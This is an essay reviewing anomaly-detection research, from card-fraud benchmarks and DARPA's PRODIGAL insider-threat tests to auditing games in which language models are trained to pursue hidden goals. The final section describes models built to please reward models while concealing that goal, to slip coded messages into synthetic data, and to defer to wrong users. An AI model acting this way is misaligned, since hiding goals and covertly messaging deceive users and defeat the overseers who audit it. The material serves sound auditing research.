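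## Benchmark tests on fraud and other data with unseen types of anomaly

Unlike case histories, benchmark tests can measure how often a detector fails. Researchers take data in which they know every type of bad case, leave some types out of the detector's training data, and then measure its recall on those types.

### Past frauds or outliers

A bank can train a detector on records of past frauds, or it can look for the customers and transactions that differ most from the norm. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, call these methods *supervised* and *unsupervised*. A supervised method needs correctly labelled records, both honest and fraudulent, and it can detect only types of fraud that have happened before. Its designers don't have to assume a motive, but it learns from the frauds the bank has caught, so any assumption that helped catch them can affect what it learns.

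Either method should catch an ordinary thief with a stolen card. He typically spends as much as he can before the bank stops the card, a pattern that resembles earlier thefts and differs from the owner's habits. Money laundering is much harder for supervised methods to detect, because it may take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme, and even then investigators won't identify every such transfer.

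Launderers also adapt. When the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, launderers began splitting larger sums into smaller deposits at different banks. Bolton and Hand mention the pessimistic view that only incompetent launderers get caught. If so, a supervised detector learns to recognise incompetent laundering. They still recommend keeping older detectors in use, because new criminals keep arriving who don't know which methods banks can already detect.

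*ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on fraud in after-hours business deposits, reviews earlier work and reports that combinations of decision trees trained on labelled cases consistently do best at detecting card fraud, insurance fraud and money laundering. But it also reports that they all fail to adapt to unseen tactics without retraining.

### A test on real card payments

*FRAUDGUESS* (Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos, 2025) compared the two methods on real card payments from an unnamed financial institution. The data included about 400 measurements of each payment and labels for some known frauds. Each detector ranked the payments from most to least suspicious, and the table shows how many of the top-ranked payments were fraudulent.

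| Detector | Trained on fraud labels? | Measurements | Frauds in top 100 | Frauds in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Yes | Over 400 | 71 | 712 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | Yes | Over 400 | 87 | 415 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Over 400 | 32 | 169 |
| Isolation forest (outliers) | No | 5 | 86 | 479 |
| Random choice | No | None | 0.1 | 2 |

The outlier detector nearly matched the best supervised one on the first 100 payments, but XGBoost was well ahead on the first 1,000. Cordeiro and colleagues say the comparison favours the supervised methods, which had far more measurements. However, they used the fraud labels to choose the outlier detector's five measurements, so it benefited from the labels too. The result suggests that anomaly detection can work well on known types of fraud if labels help designers decide what to measure. The test included only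 known types, so it didn't measure recall on new ones.

The researchers looked for new types of fraud by plotting the cards on charts and having a person circle the outlying groups. This revealed three patterns that the institution's experts hadn't known about. One card had 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 and about three minutes apart. The institution had considered them legitimate, but confirmed they were fraudulent after reviewing them. Cards in another group had many small payments of round amounts at regular intervals, which the experts found highly suspicious. The third group had rapid bursts of payments, and the experts couldn't tell whether these were fraudulent.

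The search relied on an assumption about the fraudsters' methods, though not about why they wanted the money. The researchers expected fraudsters to automate their work and repeat themselves, so they chose measurements such as the number of different amounts and the number of different gaps between payments. Someone who makes one large fraudulent purchase by hand would not stand out on these charts. Nobody can calculate the search's recall, because the number of other new frauds in the data is unknown.

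### When labels help and when they hurt

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, used data in which they knew every type. They compared detectors trained only on normal cases with detectors that also trained on some labelled anomalies. Their measure, the *relative scoring bias*, is the difference in recall between two detectors at the same false positive rate:

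$$\xi(s,s')=r(s')-r(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the two detectors' scoring methods, and $r$ is recall. If $s'$ belongs to the detector with labels, a positive value means the labels helped.

When scores follow a bell curve, there is a formula for recall:

$$r=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_0+\sigma_0\,\Phi^{-1}(q)-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Normal cases have an average score of $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, and anomalies have an average of $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$. The false positive rate is $1-q$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The threshold is $\mu_0+\sigma_0\Phi^{-1}(q)$, and the formula gives the share of anomalies that score above it.

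Suppose both standard deviations are 1, so at a false positive rate of 5% the threshold is 1.645 above the normal average. Without labels, two types of anomaly both score 2 above normal on average. The company then labels examples of one type and retrains the detector. The known type's average rises to 4, but the unseen type's falls to 1.

| Average score above normal | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
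|---|---|---|
| 4 (known type, after training) | 99% | 82% |
| 2 (both types, before training) | 64% | 14% |
| 1 (unseen type, after training) | 26% | 2% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the labels raise recall by 35 percentage points for the known type and lower it by 38 for the unseen type, so total recall improves only if the known type makes up more than about 52% of bad cases. A false positive rate of 0.1% is closer to what a company needs when bad cases are rare. At that rate, total recall improves even if the known type makes up only 15% of bad cases, because the detector without labels was already missing most of the unseen type. With the labels, however, the company catches almost none of the unseen type.

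Ye and colleagues found both gains and losses in tests with six detectors. Two learned only from normal cases, and the other four were versions of the same designs that also learned from labelled anomalies. The researchers tested them on pictures of clothing, satellite images of soil and crops, and recordings of mobile-phone frequencies during normal use and four kinds of misuse. In each test, they treated one class as normal, used a second as the labelled anomaly in training, and measured recall on every abnormal class at a false positive rate of 5%.

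In the clothing tests, tops were the normal class. The table gives the recall of one pair of detectors, Deep SVDD, which is trained without labels, and Deep SAD, which is trained with them. The bottom row is a simple average over all nine abnormal types, including three that the table leaves out.

| Type | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
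| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of nine types | 35% | 43% | 51% | 70% |

Shirts look a lot like tops, so the detector trained without labels missed most of them. Labelling some shirts fixed this and helped with coats, which were not in its training data, but recall on boots fell from 92% to 29%. Labelling sneakers, which look nothing like tops, helped with other footwear and did little harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues suggest the results likely differ because anomalies resembling normal cases force a larger change in how the detector scores everything.

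The phone recordings showed the same pattern. Labelling a narrowband attack that resembled normal use raised recall on the two narrowband attacks from almost zero to at least 93%. But recall on the two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% for one and 50% for the other.

How much detection drops depends on the detector. A detector of a different design, given labelled shirts, still caught 90% of boots, down from 98%. On the satellite images, detectors of that design missed nearly all anomalies of several types, whether or not they had labels.

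A company that wants to catch thieves who behave much like their colleagues has most to gain from labelling such cases. But those labels are also the most likely to reduce the detector's recall on other offenders, perhaps including a clumsy saboteur it was already catching.

### Blue digits

A test in *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) makes it easier to see what a detector has learned from labels. The test used handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits were normal, and so was the digit one in any colour, so a green seven was an anomaly.

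One detector learned to tell normal digits from coloured letters, used as stand-ins for anomalies, and had an AUC of 0.98. Another learned to tell normal digits from real anomalies that were all blue, and had an AUC of 0.75 over anomalies of all colours. If it had caught every blue anomaly and guessed at random on the other five colours, its AUC would have been about 0.58, so it must have learned something that also applied to other colours.

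Liznerski and colleagues also trained a program to alter anomalies until the detector classified them as normal. For the detector trained on letters, the program turned anomalies into red digits or the digit one, as it should. For the detector trained on blue anomalies, it changed a blue zero in a roughly sensible way, but not a cyan five or a yellow eight. This suggests that this detector was biased towards treating blue as the sign of an anomaly.

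In a group of tests on coloured digits, a detector that learned only from normal cases had an average AUC of 0.77, about the same as the detector trained on blue anomalies. The fall from 0.98 to 0.75 therefore doesn't show that using no anomalies would have been better. Comparing narrow with varied examples is more useful. Training on a large, varied collection of things that weren't even digits worked better than training on real anomalies of a single colour.

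### A benchmark where a few labels win

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and security. Its main result seems to contradict the results on clothing and digits. When only 1% of the anomalies in the training data had labels, most *semi-supervised* methods, which combine a few labels with many unlabelled cases, had a higher AUC than the best unsupervised method. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do the same.

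The main explanation is how Han and colleagues divided the data. They trained on a random 70% of each dataset and tested on the other 30%, with the same proportion of anomalies in both parts. They didn't keep any types of anomaly out of the training data, so a type that is common among the test anomalies is likely to be common among the training anomalies too. The benchmark therefore measures how well a few labels help a detector find more anomalies from the same mixture of types.

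Labels can also raise a detector's average recall while making it much worse at finding some types of anomaly. In the clothing tests, labelling a mixture of shirts and sneakers doubled average recall from 35% to 70%, but recall on trousers fell from 32% to 5%. If a benchmark reported only the average, the labels would look like a clear success. They would help a company whose future offenders were spread evenly over the nine types, but a company whose offenders were mostly of the type represented by trousers would catch far fewer of them.

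Han and colleagues also tested methods that use labels on four kinds of artificial anomaly. For three kinds, most of these methods did worse than the best unsupervised method for that kind, even though the labelled and test anomalies came from the same process. Anomalies within each of these three kinds could differ greatly, so a few examples were a poor guide to the rest. Labels did help with clustered anomalies, which resemble each other. The best unsupervised method varied with the kind of anomaly, so a company that doesn't know which kind to expect can't be sure of choosing the best method.

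Labels also help when bad behaviour is common. When the researchers repeated each anomaly six times, the AUC of the typical unsupervised method fell by about 16%, while that of methods using labels hardly changed. Labels would therefore be useful if many copies of an AI model shared a bad goal.

Randomly reversing 5% of labels also typically reduced the AUC of the methods that used them by less than 2%. A company's labelling errors, however, are unlikely to be random. If it has never caught an ideological spy, it has labelled every such spy as honest, so it has no correct examples to outweigh the mistakes.

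### Ways to limit the damage

A company that can't label unseen types of anomaly can still label a wider variety of known ones. *AnoOnly* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of doing so on photographs sorted into ten classes, such as cats and ships, with one class treated as normal and the other nine as abnormal. The study kept the share of anomalies with labels at 10% but varied the number of types that the labels covered. The table shows the AUC of the paper's own method.

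| Abnormal types with labels | AUC on those types | AUC on the other types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Spreading the labels over more types made the detector worse on the labelled types and better on the unlabelled ones. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of pictures. When five of the nine abnormal types have labels, there is a good chance that an unlabelled type closely resembles a labelled one, as cats resemble dogs. A new kind of offender might not resemble any labelled type.

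How a detector uses labels also matters. In *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014), Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues simulated data in which two new clusters of anomalies appeared after training. Detectors built to separate known anomalies from normal cases did worse than one that used no labels. The researchers' method, which first describes normal cases and then uses labels to adjust the description, did best.

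They also tested their method on ten days of real web traffic, to which they added 27 classes of attack. No class appeared in both the training and the test data. All the detectors worked equally well until the researchers disguised the attacks by adding text common in ordinary traffic. On the disguised attacks, the detector without labels scored 70% on AUC restricted to false positive rates up to 1%. With labels for 15% of the training data, the new method separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly.

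So labels can help to find attacks of an unseen class. One reason may be that all the attacks had the same kind of disguise, so a detector that learned to ignore it in one class could ignore it in another. However, starting from a description of normal cases does not guarantee that a detector will find unseen classes, because Deep SAD also starts from one and missed most of the boots.

The researchers reduced the share of the data they needed to label from 25% to 3% by having an expert check cases near the edge of normal behaviour and in groups with few labels so far. A company could choose cases to investigate in the same way, instead of investigating only those with the highest scores, and might find a new kind of offender sooner.

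### From types to motives

An anomaly's type in these tests depends on how it looks in the data, not on the motive behind it. Two engineers may copy the same files in the same way, one to sell them and the other to expose a safety defect. If the company records only the copying, both cases belong to the same type, and a detector trained on the first should catch the second. If the company also records debts and expensive purchases, the two cases will look less alike, and the detector may learn to rely on signs that only the first engineer shows.

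One motive can also produce several types of anomaly. The people behind the card that paid $0.99 every three minutes and the cards that made small, round payments probably all wanted money, but the cards formed separate groups on the charts. Launderers who split their deposits changed their methods but not their goal. Failures on unseen types are therefore evidence about how a detector handles new motives only to the extent that a new motive changes the behaviour the detector records.

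The tests may also make detection look easier than it is, because the boots in them aren't disguised as tops. A thief who knows how the detector works may try to look like an honest employee.

A company with enough past cases could test its own detector by removing every case that investigators attributed to a grievance, retraining the detector on the rest, and measuring its recall on the removed cases at the same false positive rate. If recall hardly changed, the detector would probably be relying on things that thieves do whatever their motive. If recall fell sharply, the detector would have learned to recognise particular kinds of thief, and the company should expect it to do badly on thieves whose motives were absent from its training data.

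## A sixteen-month test with planted insiders

The benchmark tests mostly compared detectors that use labels with detectors that don't, and none of the detectors assumed a motive. The closest thing to a direct comparison on human behaviour comes from ADAMS, a programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS)* (2010), a call for research proposals, used the 2009 Fort Hood shooting as its main example and asked for software that could spot trusted insiders before or shortly after they became malicious.

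DARPA warned in its call that anomaly detection based purely on the structure of the data would produce too many false positives. Its example targets were only one real alert in 200 by the end of the first year and one in 100 by the end of the second. DARPA calculated that the second target would still keep 16 analysts busy in an organisation of 50,000 people.

### Real employees and invented crimes

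One ADAMS project, PRODIGAL, brought together the defence contractor SAIC and four universities. It used records from commercial monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 real employees of an unnamed company. The software logged about 1,000 actions per person per working day, including emails, file copying, printing and web browsing. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, a 2017 paper by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, gives the fullest results, which cover 16 months between September 2012 and February 2014.

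A separate "red team" inserted 54 instances of misconduct, based on 28 scenarios. It was led by CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that had modelled spies and saboteurs. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, describe writing the scenarios as episodes of a fictional crime series. The team chose real employees whose jobs suited the roles and blended the invented actions into those employees' real records.

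In one scenario, three colleagues conspire to steal their employer's designs and start a rival company. The red team planted two versions in October 2012, one with 527 invented actions and the other with 468. These made up about 0.5% to 0.6% of what the chosen employees did that month. The people building the detectors didn't know which scenarios to expect and received the answer key only after producing their scores. Each detector scored *user-days*, meaning everything one employee did in one day.

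### Six imagined offenders

PRODIGAL had about 40 detectors, including six *scenario detectors*, each built around a particular kind of offender. The table combines descriptions from *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities* (Young, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) and *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014).

| Detector | Imagined offender | Some of the signals |
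|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | Technical employee, usually seeking revenge | Open hostility or a shrinking circle of contacts; attempts to disable monitoring |
| Fraudster | Junior employee in financial need and under great stress | Early logins and late logouts on the same day; anxious messages |
| IP Thief | Scientist, engineer or salesperson taking work he considers his own | Unusual file use compared with technical colleagues |
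| Ambitious Leader | Someone who recruits colleagues to help take as much as possible | Heavy file use by a person and his contacts |
| Careless User | Someone who ignores the rules without meaning harm | Unusual programs for someone in that job |
| Rager | Someone who threatens or abuses colleagues | Violent language along with other changes in behaviour |

These detectors assume more than a motive. The Ambitious Leader detector, for example, adds each employee's file activity to that of the people he exchanges instant messages with, so a leader stands out even if each conspirator takes only a few files. It then compares him with employees whose file use looks like a manager's, and counts suspicious phrases in messages. If the detector fails, its designers might have been right about the offender's ambition but wrong about his job or method.

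The other detectors also relied on assumptions. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), explain that a retired intelligence officer helped choose what to measure. He listed three things a malicious insider might do to information or systems: destroy them, misuse or corrupt them, or steal them. The team derived more than 100 measurements from this list, such as the share of an employee's file activity that involved removable drives. Such measurements don't depend on why a thief steals, so the detectors that used them were close to motive-agnostic, but they benefited from a good idea of how insiders misbehave.

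Some of these were simple "indicators" that looked for outliers in one or two kinds of activity. The more complex anomaly detectors considered many measurements together. One of them, RPAD, creates fake user-days by drawing each measurement separately from the real records, so a fake might combine one employee's printing with another's emails. A program learns to tell the fakes from the real user-days, which lets RPAD estimate how unusual a combination is. Another, RIDE, splits the data randomly into two halves and trains a program to tell them apart. The halves don't really differ, so the program can succeed only by memorising oddities. RIDE does this 100 times and flags the cases that the program repeatedly memorises.

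### How the ensemble combines detectors

An analyst with 40 rankings needs to know which one to trust. PRODIGAL's answer was an *ensemble*, a combination of detectors that produces a single ranking. It was unsupervised, so it never saw which user-days contained planted misconduct. It worked as follows:

1. Take the most suspicious 1% of user-days from each detector's ranking and pool them. Give every user-day in the pool a score of 1 and all the others 0. The researchers call this the consensus, although a user-day needs only one detector's support to get in.
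2. Find the detector whose scores correlate most closely with the consensus, and use its scores as the first version of the ensemble.
3. Take the remaining detector whose scores correlate least with the current ensemble, and average its scores in. Keep it if the new average correlates with the consensus at least as well as before. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat the third step until every detector has been either kept or discarded.

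Suppose the first detector has a correlation of 0.40 with the consensus. Averaging in a second raises this to 0.45, so the second stays. A third would lower it to 0.43, so it is left out. The method tries dissimilar detectors first because their mistakes are more likely to differ, and averaging can cancel some of them out.

### The ensemble against its rivals

The ensemble's AUC averaged 0.85 over the 16 months. The best single detector each month, which the researchers could identify only afterwards, averaged 0.89. Goldberg and colleagues describe the ensemble as coming within 5% of the best detector, which is true of the overall trend. In three months it fell 7% to 14% short, and in three others it did slightly better than any single detector.

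Twelve detectors came first in at least one month, and none was a scenario detector. A company that kept using an early winner could easily have been disappointed. The May 2013 winner had an AUC of 0.97 that month but averaged only 85% of the ensemble's AUC over the whole period.

The researchers also compared the ensemble with the most relevant scenario detector on 40 planted cases. These averages come from their published results for each case:

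| Matching scenario detector | Planted cases | Its average AUC | Ensemble's average AUC on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Leader | 7 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| IP Thief | 12 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Fraudster | 13 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Careless User | 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Saboteur | 7 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| All | 40 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The ensemble lost in three cases and tied in one. This is a surprisingly poor result for the scenario detectors, because the researchers chose the matching detector after learning what the red team had planted, so each detector was used on the kind of case it was built for. In practice, an analyst wouldn't know which of the six to consult.

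The Saboteur detector's results suggest why a roughly correct story about an offender may not be enough. Its AUC was 0.95 when the planted insider tried to get around the monitoring software, which the detector was designed to notice. On the other six cases, it scored between 0.49 and 0.69. The IP Thief detector scored 0.98 on one insider case involving theft by screenshot and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on two others. The ensemble scored 0.99, 0.81 and 0.93 on the same three cases.

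Scenario detectors could still have helped the ensemble indirectly, by adding user-days to the consensus. Young and colleagues tested this in 2014 on the first eight months of data by switching off the relevant scenario detectors. This changed which other detectors the ensemble kept, but its AUC hardly changed. The ensemble's final average had not included any scenario detectors in those months, so the test shows that this ensemble could do without them, but it doesn't rule out that another ensemble could use them.

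### What AUC hides

An investigator may need only one good lead near the top of the list to expose a whole conspiracy, and the scenario detectors look much better by that standard. The next table uses Young and colleagues' 2013 results for October 2012, when six planted conspirators had 44 bad user-days among roughly 150,000. It compares four scenario detectors with RPAD, the daily anomaly detector with the highest AUC that month.

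| Detector | Bad user-days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Leader | 6 | 12 | 15 | 0.79 |
| RPAD | 2 | 5 | 37 | 0.98 |
| IP Thief | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.84 |
| Saboteur | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Fraudster | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.71 |

The Ambitious Leader detector happened to fit the planted crime, and it was the best choice for an analyst who could check only 50 or 500 user-days. RPAD did better only much further down the list. If an analyst can review 60 user-days a day, as DARPA assumed, checking 5,000 a month would take about four analysts, and fewer than one in 100 of those user-days would be bad. The IP Thief and Saboteur detectors had higher AUCs than the Ambitious Leader detector, but neither ranked any bad user-days in its top 500.

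The results for September were similar, with the Ambitious Leader placing 43 of the 98 bad user-days in its top 500 and no other detector placing more than 20. But it left out 33 user-days entirely because they didn't fit its assumptions. This is the best evidence in the PRODIGAL papers both for building a motive-based detector and for not relying on one. A correct guess about the offender can greatly improve the top of the list, where investigators spend their time, but the top can be almost empty of offenders if the guess is wrong.

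An ideal system might therefore run the ensemble and also flag the top few cases from each scenario detector for review. But with six scenario detectors, an analyst who checked the top 50 from each in October would have reviewed up to 300 user-days. Only the 50 from the Ambitious Leader detector are known to have been much use.

Anomaly detectors could also produce excellent leads. The best detector for the two October conspiracies ranked a bad user-day from one 17th and a bad user-day from the other 13th, out of about 150,000, but nobody would have known in advance to trust that detector.

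### How far to trust planted insiders

The PRODIGAL researchers treated every real employee as innocent when they calculated these results. That assumption is reasonable because real offenders are rare, but nobody checked it. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the true false positive rate. If a detector flagged a real thief whom nobody knew about, the detection would count as a false alarm.

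Planted misconduct may also be easier to detect than real misconduct. The red team added invented actions to an employee's ordinary work, so on the chosen days he appeared to do his whole job and commit a crime as well. A real thief might do less of his normal work that day. Any artificial pattern like this would probably help general anomaly detectors more than detectors that look for signs of anger or debt.

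The scenario detectors were also at a disadvantage because the red team could give an employee a fraudster's actions but couldn't make him anxious about money for the previous six months. Unless the scriptwriters added signs of stress or hostility, the records would still show the real user's mood. This may partly explain the low scores of the Saboteur and Fraudster detectors, so those scores aren't a fair measure of how well they would find real saboteurs and fraudsters.

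In other ways, the test favoured the scenario detectors. Their designers and the red team that invented the test's scenarios both drew on CERT's published accounts of insider crimes, so they relied on much the same record of caught offenders. The designers did not know the 28 scenarios, but most were probably fairly close to what they had imagined.

Each scenario also lasted no more than a month. CERT had found that about two thirds of known insider cases developed within that time, but someone like Ana Montes, who spied for sixteen years, would be a much harder test for a detector that compares employees with their recent past.

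Finally, one research group built both kinds of detector and may have put more work into the anomaly detectors. The scenario detectors were at various stages of development, and another team might have built better ones. The results are strong evidence that a varied set of motive-agnostic detectors can find many kinds of planted misconduct, but weaker evidence about how much a well-designed motive-based detector would add.

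### Moving a detector to another company

PRODIGAL tested new scenarios inside one company. Le and Zincir-Heywood, in *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles* (2021), tested whether a detector would still work when they moved it from one company to another. The two companies in their test were artificial, from a series of datasets that CERT had produced for ADAMS and later extended. The first had 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, and the second had 4,000, five of them malicious.

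The detector was an *autoencoder*, a program that learns to compress a record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. It learns to rebuild common behaviour well, so a badly rebuilt record is suspicious. The researchers trained it on records from the first company and measured how well it separated malicious employees from innocent ones at the second.

| Training data | AUC with original measurements | AUC with each employee compared with his own past 30 days |
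|---|---|---|
| The second company itself | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| The first company | 0.511 | 0.908 |

The transferred detector was almost useless with the original measurements, but it did well when each measurement was converted to a percentile of the employee's own recent behaviour. Sending 40 emails a day might be unusual at one company and ordinary at another, but a sudden jump from an employee's usual number can mean much the same at both. The PRODIGAL team had also found that percentiles calculated over each user's own days gave the best results. A detector built without an assumed motive can still fail in a new setting because it was built on too many assumptions about what is normal.

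The autoencoder also didn't find every kind of offender equally well. When the researchers trained and tested it on the second company, it could catch an administrator who put spying software on his supervisor's computer while flagging only 0.04% of innocent employees. To catch an employee who uploaded documents to Dropbox after layoffs in his group, it had to flag 26% of innocent employees, or more than 1,000 people. Both men had a grievance, but only the administrator did something that looked very odd in the records.

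A detector that looked for grievances might have done better on the second man, but this would prove little. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* (2013) explains how they generated the early CERT data and uses the same Dropbox scenario as an example. In their program, a drop in job satisfaction makes an employee less punctual. A detector that treated lateness as a sign of resentment would work on this data because the programmers had built in the same assumption. Glasser and Lindauer say such data can test whether a detector finds the people who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious.

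Le and Zincir-Heywood also varied how many of the 200 employees in the training data were malicious. The autoencoder did best when there were 30 or fewer malicious employees, but it became less accurate as their number rose, apparently because it learned to treat some of their behaviour as normal. Two of the other three methods were much less affected, including an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the cases that are quickest to separate from the rest. The choice of anomaly detector therefore matters if bad behaviour might be common.

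### Later work on insider data

Recent studies have focused on reducing errors and improving the tests, rather than on whether to assume a motive. *RMSL* (2025) argues that detectors trained only on normal behaviour miss too much and raise too many false alarms, because no training set can include every normal pattern. It adds rough labels that show that a period contains something bad, but not which action it was.

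*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a system that reduces false alarms by requiring several kinds of evidence. On the artificial company with 1,000 employees, false alarms fell from about 80 a day with simple rules and thresholds to about six. The full system also tries to reason about what an insider is thinking, but the CERT data contains only logs of actions, so this test used sequences of behaviour instead. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether reasoning about motives helps.

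Such results are difficult to compare. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that some researchers report how many insiders they find within a fixed investigation budget, while others report measures based on the same curve as the AUC, and that these choices can hide the practical burden of false positives. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises the CERT data for its limited variety of behaviour, including its lack of attacks in which an insider manipulates colleagues. It offers an artificial benchmark for language-model detectors, with the kinds of chat threads, project tickets and internal documents that modern offices produce.

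## Auditing games with language models

PRODIGAL's red team could add a fraudster's actions to an employee's records, but it couldn't give the employee a fraudster's motive. Researchers can come closer with a language model, because they can train it to pursue a goal they choose. In an *auditing game*, one team gives a model a hidden goal or behaviour, which can be as strange as the team likes, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

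### Chocolate in the soup

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game for Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believes reward models like, in three stages:

1. The model learned from invented documents that reward models have 52 biases. According to the documents, reward models like chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, and answers that end by recommending a film.
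2. The researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and left out the other five.
3. They trained it to keep its goal secret.

Leaving out five of the 52 biases let the researchers test what the model had learned. A model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on the other five, while a model that wanted to please reward models would. The model did act on them, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, when they rebuilt the experiment with a publicly available model. The model's secrecy also fits the goal of pleasing reward models, because one of the 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect an AI's behaviour.

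Suppose a user asks this model for a tomato soup recipe, and the model adds dark chocolate. A detector for power-seeking would give the model a low score no matter how many recipes it checked, because adding chocolate to soup doesn't help the model gain power.

An anomaly detector has a better chance of catching such a model. Suppose ordinary models put chocolate in 1% of savoury recipes and the audited model does so in 40%. Each savoury recipe with chocolate then multiplies the odds that the model is abnormal by 40. But this doesn't reveal the goal, because the developers may have trained the model on too many dessert cookbooks, or a chocolate company may have paid them. To find the goal, an auditor has to collect other oddities, such as the population of a country in brackets after its name, and look for what they have in common.

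Chocolate in soup is harmless, but the goal that led the model to add it may not be. A model that does whatever it thinks its graders like could flatter users or hide its mistakes if it believed graders liked that. The chocolate is useful because it is an early, visible sign of that goal.

Some assumed motives would have worked here. Mallen and Shlegeris predicted reward seeking, among other motives, and an auditor who suspected it could have told the model about a new bias and checked whether it complied. The game is therefore a good argument against looking only for power seeking, but not against assuming a motive at all.

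Four teams of human auditors played the game. Three could search the training data and examine the model's internal workings, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. We can't tell from this comparison how much each kind of access mattered. In July 2025, Anthropic repeated the game with AI agents as auditors and found that searching the data and interpreting the internals were both key to winning.

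A single agent won only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. An agent that settles on an early guess behaves much like a detector built on an assumed motive, even if its designers didn't tell it to look for a particular motive.

However, the training data contained documents that openly described the biases. If a goal arose by accident, probably no document would describe it, so searching the data would be less useful.

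### Fourteen behaviours and a search for sabotage

A single game tests only one goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

Some of the behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, would be on most lists of worries, but others probably wouldn't. One model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and another becomes far peppier as a conversation goes on. A third puts coded messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it believes it is generating synthetic data.

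The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so each behaviour had 64 runs per set. This scoring measures recall but gives little information about false alarms, since the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model had something to find.

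One of the tools was Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes short "seed instructions" that describe scenarios to test. For each seed, an AI auditor plans and carries out an interaction with the model, and an AI judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Assumptions about the model enter through the seeds. AuditBench used 106 default seeds, which largely involved high-stakes opportunities for sabotage.

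With those seeds, Petri is partly a motive-based detector. But its judge also scores bizarre behaviour of any kind, and the agent received summaries of the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with Petri and with some of the other tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatic variety | 58.0% |
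| Writing the user's messages, with automatic variety | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with automatic variety | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Giving the agent Petri's transcripts made it perform slightly worse. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs without Petri. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. Testing these ideas leaves the agent less time to discover unusual goals, such as that of a model that objects to people insulting a toaster.

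Yet Petri helped a lot with one behaviour that isn't sabotage, deferring to users who are wrong. The agent identified this in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it, probably because Petri's long conversations gave the models more chances to give in. Petri made the agent worse at identifying models that withhold information when a user might harm animals, with 37 successes compared to 60 without it. These two changes almost cancel out, so the other twelve behaviours account for all of the net loss of about 40 successes over 896 runs.

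The assumption that a bad model will commit sabotage may not explain the whole loss, because other tools also misled the agent. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activations to make it more truthful, hurt the agent's performance more than Petri did. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating. Any noisy source of leads can waste an agent's time this way, whether or not it is built on an assumed motive.

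The agent could also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of the peppy model directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy, a familiar fault in language models. Jack Teixeira's supervisors may have similarly misjudged his reading of intelligence reports.

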